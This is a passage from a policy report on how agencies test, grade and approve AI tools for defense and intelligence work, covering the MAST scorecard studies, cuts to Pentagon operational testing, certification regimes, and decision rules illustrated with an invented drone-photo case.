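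Software can enforce some limits immediately. Blasch and colleagues give the example of a car whose AI switches itself off when fog makes its images too noisy and returns control to the driver. This keeps the AI within its tested conditions, but the driver has to take over when driving is especially hard. The trial should therefore include the handover. For a recognition tool that stops at 4 km, testers would need to know whether the crew still has the skill to identify a vehicle unaided.

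### Who does the testing in US defense

The US military separates checks against specifications from operational testing. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, beyond meeting its technical specifications. Operational testing is therefore close to validation. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organizations, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees their operational testing from within the Pentagon.

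Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons that performed badly, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, which makes it harder for the people who run a weapons program to hide a bad result.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found functions that were redundant or not required by law, which affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year while the office kept its legal duties.

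GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programs to oversee, some in fields they didn't know, and they lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) names electronic warfare as one of the fields that lost expertise, and reports that the office previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The office has since regained some positions. Those that GAO lists by unit total 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

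The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Some left the list because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, so not all of the drop is a loss of oversight. The gap in oversight is larger for programs on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programs were on the office's list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this track to avoid operational testing.

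In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. In a letter published by Warren's office (2026), they argued that the cuts endanger troops and waste money, and that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them as of May 2026. They also asked why all the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reported the removal. Those reports let outsiders learn which weapons had failed and check whether anyone had fixed them.

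Supporters of the reorganization are right that troops also die when a useful weapon is delayed, and that duplicated tests add delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former senior officials thought the plan could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. Neither side has yet shown results. GAO documented a loss of capacity and the staff's warnings about hidden faults, but not a faulty weapon that the old office would have caught. Hegseth's memo contains no breakdown of the savings and no estimate of how much sooner any weapon would arrive. On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case, because an office can't find faults in programs that it has no time or expertise to examine.

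Better testing policies would help whoever does the testing. A GAO review in December 2025 found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending mostly did not reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted seven fully and five in part. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not addressed any of them by August.

DOT&E's list covers weapon systems, so it would probably never have included a text summarizer. The desk that uses the summarizer will usually have to organize its own trial, perhaps with help from its service's test organization. The desk should at least give someone outside the project the power to report a failure to the official who approves the tool.

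### NIST's draft standard on AI testing

A desk that organizes its own trial would benefit from a common standard, and NIST has begun work on one. In March 2025, it started a project to write "zero drafts," preliminary texts for the private committees that develop voluntary standards. NIST chose AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation as one of the first two topics and accepted comments on a detailed outline until 12 September 2025. At that stage, it had proposed definitions and a structure but had not yet published the text of the standard.

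The remaining steps could take years. NIST planned to write the full draft, invite comments again and submit the draft to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. That committee and its international counterpart would each have to take up the proposal, and NIST would then have no more influence over it than a typical contributor.

Even a finished standard of this kind would leave the hardest choices to the buyer, such as the pass mark for wrong links or the maximum distance for recognizing a vehicle. NIST intends it as a general framework because AI and its testing methods are changing too quickly for detailed rules. It would help a supplier and an agency use "verification" and "validation" to mean the same things, and make clear that results apply to a particular time. Before requiring compliance in a contract, an agency should check whether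 a final version exists. Until one does, the agency can define the terms in the contract and name the software version, the operating conditions and the people who will take part in the trial.

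## Whether higher scores mean better decisions

A trial with users can also test the scorecard itself. If two versions of a tool differ only in the features that earn MAST grades, and people make better decisions with the higher-graded version, a buyer has good reason to prefer high grades. Salehi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with Facewise and READIT, the face-matching and text-analysis tools they had built around MAST. They mainly tested whether MAST grades correlate with users' trust, but also measured how well people did the work.

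### How the experiment worked

For face matching, the researchers recruited 152 security officers at three US airports and dropped six for very slow responses or very low accuracy. That left 73 officers randomly assigned to the high-MAST version of Facewise and 73 to the low-MAST version. The officers judged whether an ID photo and a "live" photo showed the same person, saw the tool's answer, and then made a final decision. The high-MAST version displayed its confidence and had a page explaining how it worked and what data it was trained on. The low-MAST version gave little more than "same" or "different."

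For text analysis, 23 DHS intelligence analysts used READIT, 11 with the high-MAST version and 12 with the low-MAST version. They had about an hour to find a terrorist plot hidden among news reports from a fictional city and write 250 words on the type of activity and the group behind it. Some of the news reports formed convincing false leads. Two researchers scored each analyst's report from 1 to 5, depending on how much of it concerned the real plot, and used the lower score when they disagreed.

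Afterward, every participant graded their tool on the nine MAST questions, using the 1-to-4 scale for totals from 9 to 36. A total of 26.5 on this scale equals 17.5 on the original 0-to-27 scale, about the same as ACT's 17. Participants also completed two established trust questionnaires, a 12-item one about trust in general and a 15-item one about a tool's purpose, process and performance.

### What the researchers found

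The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions really had the same effect.

| Measure | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | p | READIT, high | READIT, low | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | <0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| MAST accuracy grade (1 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.42 | 0.005 | 3.18 | 1.92 | <0.001 |
| Trust, 12-item scale (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
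| Trust, 15-item scale (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Credibility of results (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 0.712 | 5.39 | 4.44 | 0.033 |
| Quality of work | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 of 5 | 3.33 of 5 | 0.505 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 | 274 | 214 | 0.137 |

Users noticed the extra features and graded the high-MAST versions higher. They also trusted those versions somewhat more, although for Facewise the difference was clear on only one of the two trust scales. Salehi and colleagues suspect the wording of the scales matters, because the 12-item scale includes negative statements, such as that the system looks deceptive, and the 15-item scale has none. For READIT, neither overall trust score differed significantly, but there was a significant difference on the part of the 15-item scale about the tool's purpose (4.09 against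 2.77).

Work quality did not clearly improve with the high-MAST version of either tool. For face matching, the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about half a point worse to 4.5 points better, so the high-MAST features might help a little. An experiment would need about 220 officers per version to have a good chance of confirming a true gain of 2 points. The evidence that the high-MAST version takes longer is stronger. If officers did nothing but compare faces, they would get through about 320 an hour with the low-MAST version and 270 with the high-MAST one. An airport would have to decide whether an uncertain gain of 2 correct answers in 100 is worth a queue that moves 15 percent more slowly.

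The READIT result is much less certain. With so few analysts, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 2 points or more on a 5-point scale. The scores were also very uneven. If they were whole numbers, only one set fits the published average and spread for the high-MAST group: five 1s, one 2, one 4 and four 5s, so most of these analysts either found the plot or missed it completely. If two of the five who scored 1 had found it, the high-MAST group would have had the higher average. These figures are not good evidence that transparency makes analysts worse.

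READIT's topic chart, one of the features meant to raise the high-MAST version's visualization grade, may have confused people. In pilot tests, users without analytic training thought that larger bubbles meant more important topics, when they meant more frequent ones. The researchers explained the chart in a training video but did not check whether the analysts had understood it. A list of topics might have served the analysts better.

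### Grades and trust from the same person

The link with trust was stronger when the researchers compared individual users. People who gave a tool a higher MAST total tended to trust it more. The totals accounted for 31 to 37 percent of the variation in trust among the officers, depending on the trust scale, and about 60 percent among the analysts.

However, each person gave the grades and answered the trust questions in one sitting. An officer who had just watched the tool confuse two brothers might mark everything down, and one who liked the tool might mark everything up. The nine grades do seem to reflect a general impression. Their internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between items. Marcoci and colleagues found a low correlation for accuracy, which suggests that their trained raters separated accuracy from good presentation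 better than people who had used a new tool for half an hour.

The journal article's regression says that READIT's perceived risk falls by 4.9 for each extra MAST point. That is impossible on a risk scale from 1 to 5, so the figure needs correcting before anyone uses it. The slope probably means that each extra point of risk is associated with about 5 fewer MAST points.

### One algorithm, two accuracy grades

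Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, so their answers were equally accurate. But the officers graded the high-MAST version 2.82 for accuracy and the low-MAST version 2.42. Something other than the tool's actual accuracy must explain the difference.

The way the researchers asked the question probably explains much of it. Next to each MAST question, participants saw a description of the relevant features of their version. Under accuracy, the high-MAST group read that their tool displays a certainty score and gives details of its performance, while the low-MAST group read that theirs does neither. An officer could grade those descriptions without remembering any of the faces. One of the credibility questions was more directly about how accurate the results appeared, and the two groups' credibility ratings were almost identical (4.31 and 4.23).

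A buyer who collects MAST grades from users should therefore not treat the accuracy grade as a measurement of accuracy. If two products use the same model but one has a better help page, their grades may differ by as much as they did here. The buyer would do better to have testers count the errors and to ask users about what they can judge, such as whether they understood the confidence score.

The algorithm's actual accuracy depended on how hard the pairs were. In their 2023 preprint, Salehi and colleagues report that it was right on more than 95 percent of the easy pairs and around 60 percent of the hard ones, many of which showed siblings. The journal version gives about 56 percent for the hard pairs. The experiment had 40 pairs of each kind, so the algorithm's overall accuracy was about 77 percent. At a checkpoint where 99 percent of the pairs were easy, its accuracy would be about 95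 percent.

An accurate disclosure can earn a good grade and still mislead a careful reader. The high-MAST version's details page described the algorithm's performance on the developers' own data, where it had reached 95 percent accuracy. An officer who applied that figure to this task would expect 4 errors in 80 pairs, but there were about 18.

The officers' final accuracy, 75 to 77 percent, was also about what the algorithm would have achieved alone, so on average they do not seem to have improved on it much. They may have corrected some of its errors and overruled about as many of its right answers. Comparing their first judgments with their final ones would show whether this happened.

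### The objections and the researchers' replies

The most obvious objection is that the design is circular, because the researchers used MAST to choose the better version's features and then used MAST grades to show that it was better. Salehi and colleagues reply that the graders had no part in designing the tools or creating MAST, so they had no reason to favor the high-MAST versions. They also argue that researchers should check whether a scale can distinguish two systems built to differ on it before testing it on outside systems.

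Both replies are reasonable within limits. A scale that couldn't detect these differences would be useless, and this one detected them on all nine criteria for Facewise and six of nine for READIT. But the result shows only that users can recognize the features MAST rewards, especially when a description mentions them. It doesn't show that MAST rewards the right features. To show that, the grades would have to predict something the designers did not build in. The obvious candidate is the quality of the work, which did not differ significantly.

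The researchers say that they had few analysts because working analysts are hard to recruit, and that the effects on READIT's ratings were strong enough to show up anyway. That is true of the MAST total, which differed by 8 points, but it doesn't help with report quality. They also list reasons why performance might have stayed the same even if MAST is sound, including an algorithm that was far from the best available and too little variety in the face images.

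The researchers accept a third objection almost entirely. They measured how much people trusted the tools but not whether that trust matched the tools' reliability. They write that checking this might be possible for Facewise, because every pair has a correct answer. It would be harder for READIT, which organizes documents but never recommends a conclusion that an analyst could accept or reject.

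### Designing a tool to score well

The same group turned its experience with READIT into *PADTHAI-MM*, a design method with a cycle of ten steps. After setting error limits and target grades, a team thinks up features to reach those targets, combines them in mockups and asks outsiders to grade the mockups. It revises or drops the weaker ideas, builds working prototypes and tests them with likely users on realistic tasks. The team then decides whether to finish the tool, change it or start again.

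This order has advantages. The team considers uncertainty and sourcing while changes are still easy to make, and it has to hear from people outside the project twice. Engineers with no background in design also get a concrete list to work from, which most statements of AI principles do not provide.

The group's own example also reveals a weakness, since a design earned high grades even though it was probably impractical to build. The first version of READIT was supposed to collect social media posts on a topic, measure their influence and summarize the most important ones. The team showed mockups to 43 people recruited online, who watched a narrated walk-through but never used the tool. The high-MAST mockup got significantly higher grades on eight of the nine criteria, and higher trust ratings. Yet feedback from pilot participants and project stakeholders strongly suggested that the team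 could not build it as a credible prototype for real analysts, partly because no suitable data set existed. The team designed the version with news reports instead.

So a tool that didn't exist had met its MAST targets. The method did catch the problem, because the team also asked whether the design was feasible. But a supplier with a good slide presentation could get high grades the same way, so an assessor should accept user grades only from people who have done real work with the product.

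A design team's own grades can differ from its users'. The designers aimed for "excellent" on every criterion in the high-MAST version, for a total of 36, and judged that their design would achieve it. The analysts gave it 27.8, or about "good" on average. They gave the low-MAST version 19.9, close to its target of 18. If a supplier's own staff fill in its scorecard, a buyer might reasonably expect users to give similarly lower scores at the top of the scale.

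When the group then looked at which features were associated with trust, the strongest link was between READIT's "About" tab, which describes the platform and its technology, and users' belief that the tool could serve their purpose. This estimate is tentative because it rests on 23 analysts and on the designers' own view of which features serve which criteria. But it fits the concern that documents can reassure people whether or not they help them find a plot.

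*PADTHAI-MM* requires MAST ratings of the mockups but only encourages teams to measure whether a prototype improves decisions. An agency that adopts the method should require that measurement too and set a target for it at the start. For the summarizer, the target might be that analysts using it notice at least as many contradictions between reports as analysts who read the reports themselves. The READIT team judged its second version a success on its functions and MAST grades alone. That was fair for a research platform, but an agency buying a tool for daily work would have needed to know why the reports were no better.

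### How to measure calibrated trust

Suppose two officers each see 100 pairs of faces, and the tool is right on 80. The first officer accepts 79 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and so makes 83 correct decisions. The second accepts 74 of the right answers but only 6 of the wrong ones, and makes 88. The first officer followed the tool 95 times and would probably report more trust in it. The second officer's trust is better calibrated, but an assessor who relied only on a trust questionnaire might count it as a fault.

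Researchers should measure the share of the AI's right answers that people accept and the share of its wrong answers that they accept, and report the two separately. A tool that raises the first and lowers the second has helped people tell good answers from bad, while one that raises both has only made them more compliant. Overall agreement with the AI can rise in either case, so a single figure for it can't show which has happened.

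*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to this. People made decisions with an AI that was right only 60 percent of the time, and the researchers varied the information that came with its advice. People decided better with some extra information than with none. Explanations of the AI's individual answers and information about the task's context helped about equally. But the explanations made people rely on the AI more, while the context helped them agree with it when that was appropriate. More information also slowed decisions, as in the MAST study.

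MAST could give both kinds of information the same grade, because it rewards a system for helping users understand its results. A designer who wants calibrated trust would have to test each kind separately.

*PADTHAI-MM* reports that in a 2024 follow-up to the MAST research, Cohen and colleagues found that how people interacted with a face-matching tool helped explain when MAST-inspired features led to better decisions. DHS is also funding a project, described in CAOE's *CHIMERAS*, on how people and AI can perform better together at security screening.

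### Equal algorithms, unequal partners

Even an exact error rate for the algorithm may not predict how well people will work with it. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied four commercial face recognition algorithms with comparable performance. The researchers looked for pairs of different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match, and asked 801 volunteers without special training whether pairs showed the same person. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms, nine of different people and three of the same person.

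The reviewers caught some of the errors, but the number varied by algorithm. They also did worse on errors that still occur under a stricter security setting. A stricter setting requires a closer resemblance for a match, so the few strangers the algorithm still wrongly matches look very much alike to people too.

An assurance case that counts human review as a safeguard can underestimate errors if it assumes reviewers catch the same share of false matches at every algorithm setting. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 false matches in 10 million comparisons at a loose setting and reviewers catch 70 percent, leaving 300. At a strict setting, it makes 10 false matches and reviewers catch 40 percent, leaving 6. The strict setting still leaves far fewer errors, but an agency that assumed reviewers would catch 70 percent would have expected 3.

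The comparison between algorithms used only nine image pairs showing different people for each algorithm. The researchers chose these pairs to be among the hardest, so a few unusual faces could account for part of the difference. The volunteers also never saw the algorithm's decision, while a real reviewer knows that the algorithm has reported a match and may defer to it. The study still gives buyers a reason to test a product together with the people who will review its results, because two algorithms with the same error rate, and therefore the same accuracy grade, could leave different numbers of errors after review.

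Face matching has also improved since Salehi and colleagues built Facewise. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that DHS found the systems at some US airports more than 99 percent accurate. With such a tool, an officer would see, on average, less than one error in 80 typical pairs. Better explanations could hardly raise overall accuracy, so it would be more useful to test whether officers still notice a rare mistake after weeks of correct answers. That test would need planted errors and far more than half an hour.

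### Two studies of surgical checklists

Hospitals offer better evidence than AI projects on whether a checklist can change results, because hospitals can count deaths. Two large studies of similar surgical checklists reached very different conclusions.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies and a count of sponges.

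A much larger test followed in Ontario, which began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. Nearly all of them introduced one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital introduced its checklist with a three-month period after.

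| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations at 101 hospitals |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% (p = 0.003) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% (p < 0.001) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

The checklist may still have had an effect in Ontario. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death after its introduction were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 percent interval from 0.80 to 1.03. If the checklist caused this small fall, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But the interval excludes a reduction close to the halving of deaths found in the first study.

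One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals did not really use the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations, but these figures are self-reported and come from 2013, well after most of the operations in the study. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted the figures. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing, and the record will look the same as if the team had stopped to talk.

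Haynes and colleagues found direct evidence that teams changed what they did, though far from completely. They tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and teams completed all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist and 57 percent afterward. Urbach and colleagues had Ontario hospitals' reports of compliance but no comparable count of what happened in the operating rooms.

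Another explanation is that the improvement came mainly from training, and the list was only part of the cause. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, support from its management and feedback on its own weaknesses, and the researchers visited every site. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the list or the change in culture around it caused the improvement. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a broader safety program had found effects as large. But 97 of the 101 hospitals in their Ontario study also had some special program or education for the checklist. If training explains the difference in results, its quality must have mattered, and the Ontario study did not measure that.

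The patients also differed. About 61 percent of the Ontario operations did not require a hospital stay, and a fifth were eye operations, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Among the 2009 hospitals, death rates fell clearly in the poorer countries (2.1 to 1.0 percent), but the fall in the richer ones (0.9 to 0.6 percent) was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The difference in patients is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's emergency patients either, and their death rate was 4.5 percent before the checklist.

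Finally, both studies compare results before and after the checklist without a control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have raised or lowered deaths. Later work has not settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found mixed results. The more recent *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a study of all Scotland's acute hospitals, where surgical deaths fell by 37 percent in relative terms after a national program introduced the checklist. Patients who had no surgery had no similar improvement, so a general trend in Scottish hospitals is a less likely cause. But the checklist was part of a wider safety strategy, so this study also cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the strategy.

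The training explanation seems the strongest of these, followed closely by weak compliance. The two are hard to separate because well-trained teams are more likely to use the list properly. Both matter when an agency writes a scorecard item about its users. "Analysts check each link before copying a sentence" resembles an item on a surgical checklist, and a unit that reports 100 percent compliance with it has shown very little. An assessor could instead use the software's logs to see how often analysts opened the linked report, and plant a few wrong links to see how many they catch.

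A surgical team uses its checklist during the operation, when it can still fix a problem such as missing blood. But an assessor usually completes an AI scorecard before the work starts, so the scorecard can improve decisions only if it changes which tool the agency buys, how the supplier builds that tool or how people use it.

### Testing a scorecard against field results

Neither the MAST validation study nor *PADTHAI-MM* followed a tool into everyday use, so neither shows whether a high grade predicts good performance in practice. An agency with many tools could test this by recording each tool's grades before deployment, withholding them from the people who later measure performance, and comparing grades with performance after a year.

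The agency would need a measure of performance that can be compared across different jobs. Error rates for a summarizer and a face matcher have little in common, but the agency could measure how much better the same staff perform with each tool than without it. With 30 tools, the correlation between grades and improvement would have to reach about 0.36 before the agency could be reasonably confident that the correlation wasn't due to chance. A weaker correlation could still exist, but it would be of little use for choosing between two products.

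The agency should also correlate each criterion's grades separately with the quality of analysts' decisions. Sourcing grades might predict which summarizers help analysts while visualization grades predict nothing, and this difference would not be visible in the total score. With nine criteria, one or two could easily look useful by chance, so the agency would have to check any promising result on the next year's tools.

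The hardest problem is that agencies usually deploy only the tools that scored well. If every tool in the comparison has a total above 20, there are no low scorers to compare them with, and even a good scorecard will look like a poor predictor of decision quality. The agency could avoid this by trying some low-scoring tools on closed cases, where the right answer is known and a bad summary can't hurt anyone.

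## Deciding what to approve, for which use and for how long

An official who must approve or refuse a tool this month can't wait a year to see whether its grades predicted its performance. The official has grades, test results and perhaps certificates from other bodies, and needs to work out how much of the decision each one covers.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate can cover anything from a whole company to one job done by one team. For the summarizer, the possibilities are:

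| What the certificate names | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An organization | The supplier manages its AI work according to a standard | Whether this product is any good |
| A process | The supplier has a sound procedure for testing updates | Whether the latest update passed |
| A model version | Version 4.1 of the language model passed a test | Whether the search tool finds the right reports |
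| A whole system | The model, search tool and filter work together | Whether they suit this desk's reports |
| One use | This desk's analysts can use the system for the morning digest | Whether another desk can, or this one next year |

An analyst can learn more from the certificates lower in the table, but they apply to fewer people and go out of date sooner. MTSI has its assessors define the scope before they start, including the systems, life-cycle stages and computing environments it covers. A buyer should look for the same details on any certificate.

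ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits with which it runs its AI work. To certify an organization, an outside auditor examines records and interviews staff. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditor doesn't count wrong links, so one certified supplier's summarizer could get 1 link in 100 wrong and another's could get 10 wrong. The certificate is still useful evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for handling a reported fault. The buyer should check that the certificate covers the team that built the summarizer, since a company can choose to certify just one of its offices.

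Under the EU's AI Act, a conformity assessment covers a particular system and its intended purpose. Before selling a system for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, the provider must show that the system meets requirements including data, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own systems. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval. The certificates these bodies issue last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

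The Act originally set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so a buyer should check the dates in the current text. The Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a supplier sells the same face matcher to an army and to a company, the civilian version still has to comply. The army could use the civilian version's assessment as evidence about the civilian purpose, but it would have to test the tool for its own purpose.

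In its regulatory notice *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), Britain's Military Aviation Authority says the safety case for the complete system should include all risks from AI, along with the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them.

### How US defense authorizes an AI system

US defense officials follow the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) when they grant an authorization to operate. The framework's seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), supplements the prepare, select and assess steps with guidance on AI threats.

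The summarizer's owner categorizes it by how much harm would follow if someone read its information without permission, altered it or made it unavailable. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommends re-examining a system's outputs at least at each reauthorization. This matters for a summarizer because a summary of 200 harmless reports can reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

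The owner then selects security controls, such as access limits and activity logs, from a NIST catalog. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls in the catalog that AI may affect. They match these controls to threats in four parts of a system: its operating environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. They also describe the risk that remains after the controls are in place. For example, engineers can guard against poisoned data by checking new data against a trusted baseline, but the baseline may be incomplete or unlike the data the system receives in use.

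Assessors check the controls, partly by interviewing the people who run the system. If they find a serious flaw, engineers fix it and retest the model, because a security fix can change how the model works. The authorizing official uses the results to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the engineers can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official can refuse the system, or approve it and record the flaw in a plan with deadlines for dealing with it. A system that skipped steps or lacks evidence can get only a limited authorization with conditions.

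After approval, a security team monitors the system and reviews its controls at least once a year. An official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system but has to justify that in writing.

In September 2025, the Department of Defense announced a faster scheme. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as a replacement for the framework, but the chart in the department's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches each of the scheme's five phases to the framework's steps. *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Carroll, 2026), still treated the framework as the governing process in August 2026. A supplier should therefore expect to produce much the same evidence as before. The main change is more automated monitoring, with a watch officer who can disconnect a high-risk system.

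### What the authorization leaves out

An authorization covers matters such as who can read the reports inside the summarizer, whether an outsider could have altered the model, and whether anyone scans the software for known flaws. It does not establish how many links are wrong, whether the tool omits dissenting reports, or whether analysts write better assessments with it. Kressel and colleagues exclude reliability and explainability as not directly related to security. The Department of Defense likewise sets no performance expectations in its guide. It states that authorizing officials are "not responsible for model performance," although performance figures should inform their decisions about risk.

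The guide requires an authorization for the computers and software that host a model, but not for the model itself. The model gets a security assessment, which goes into the host's file. Adding a model to an approved host therefore doesn't usually require a new authorization, though the official can demand one. This makes sense for security, because a new model may create no new way into the network, but it could still double the number of wrong links.

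*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War (Defense Department) instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, fills part of this gap. It requires components to define measurable performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability," verify them before deployment and monitor them in use. But the components choose the benchmarks themselves, and the rules are in a section on AI in software development, so a component could argue that they don't cover a summarizer it bought for analysts.

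An agency can close the rest of the gap by requiring the authorizing official to sign for security and a named person on the mission side to sign for performance. Neither could then assume that the other had checked for wrong links.

### Four decision rules

The person who signs off on performance needs a rule for turning the evidence into a decision. The simplest rule is a pass mark for the total score, which lets a high score on one item make up for a low score on another.

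Requiring a minimum grade on every item prevents that, but makes it easy to reject a good tool by mistake. Suppose a tool deserves to pass all nine items, but assessors have a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting the tool is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Setting minimums on only three critical items lowers it to about 14 percent. The official has to choose those items before seeing the grades, and accept that a weakness on any other item won't stop the approval.

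An official can also approve a tool with conditions, such as limits on who can use it, on what inputs and until when, but somebody has to enforce them. A limit built into the software, such as a block on files in untested languages, is more dependable than an instruction in a memo that some staff may not have read.

### An invented case

The following tool, brigade and test are invented. A brigade's drones take 2,000 photos a day, of which about 20 show a missile launcher. The analysts have time to examine 400, and at present they choose them at random. A supplier offers a tool that marks photos that may show a launcher, so that the analysts can examine those first. An assessor grades version 2.3 on MAST's nine criteria:

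| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | Each mark links to the original photo, and a datasheet describes the training photos |
| Uncertainty | 2 | The tool displays a confidence score, which testers checked on bare ground |
| Distinguishing | 2 | Marks are separate from the photo, but analysts' corrections look the same as the tool's marks |
| Analysis of alternatives | 0 | The tool never suggests what else an object could be |
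| Customer relevance | 3 | It does the job the analysts asked for |
| Logical argumentation | 2 | It highlights the features behind each mark |
| Consistency | 3 | Repeated runs give the same result |
| Accuracy | 3 | The test result meets the brigade's requirement |
| Visualization | 3 | It draws a box around each suspected launcher |
| Total | 21 of 27 | |

Independent testers ran the tool on 600 photos of launchers, and it found 564, or 94 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 92 to 96 percent, and the brigade requires the lower end to be at least 90. In a short trial, the tool flagged about 100 harmless photos a day, which the analysts have time to check. The testers took all their photos on bare ground, but the brigade's area has snow from December to March.

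The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | At least 18 of 27 | Approve |
| Minimum on every item | At least a 1 | Refuse, because of the 0 for alternatives |
| Minimum on critical items | At least a 3 for accuracy and a 2 for uncertainty | Approve |
| Approval with conditions | The same critical minimums, and a test in each condition of use | Approve on bare ground only |

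The refusal is hard to defend, because an analyst who is about to examine the photo doesn't need the tool to list alternatives. The total-score rule gives a sensible answer by luck, because the tool would still pass with a total of exactly 18 if its accuracy grade were 0. The minimums on critical items suit this use best, but none of the nine grades shows that nobody has tested the tool on snow, so an official who looked only at the grades would approve it for the winter too.

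With conditions, the approval statement might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Approved system | Version 2.3, with the current drone camera and server |
| Approved use | Choosing which photos the brigade's trained analysts examine first |
| Evidence | Found 564 of 600 launchers on bare ground (94 percent, interval 92 to 96) |
| Prohibited uses | Choosing targets; reporting a launcher before an analyst has examined the photo; deleting unmarked photos |
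| Untested condition | Switch the tool off when snow covers the ground, until it has found at least 96 of 100 launchers in a test on snow |
| Monitoring | Analysts spend their remaining time on unmarked photos chosen at random, and record every launcher the tool missed |
| Expiry | Six months after signature; the tool goes off unless the official renews the approval |
| Triggers for retesting | A new model version, camera or flying height; a new type of launcher or camouflage; 5 or more missed launchers in a week |
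| Responsible person | The head of the analysis section, who can suspend the tool at any time |

The snow test requires 96 of 100 because that is the lowest score that puts the lower end of the interval above 90 percent. The monitoring trigger comes from a similar calculation. If the tool keeps finding 94 percent of launchers, the analysts' random checks should turn up about one missed launcher a week, and five or more in less than 1 percent of weeks. If the tool found only half, the checks would turn up about 11 a week.

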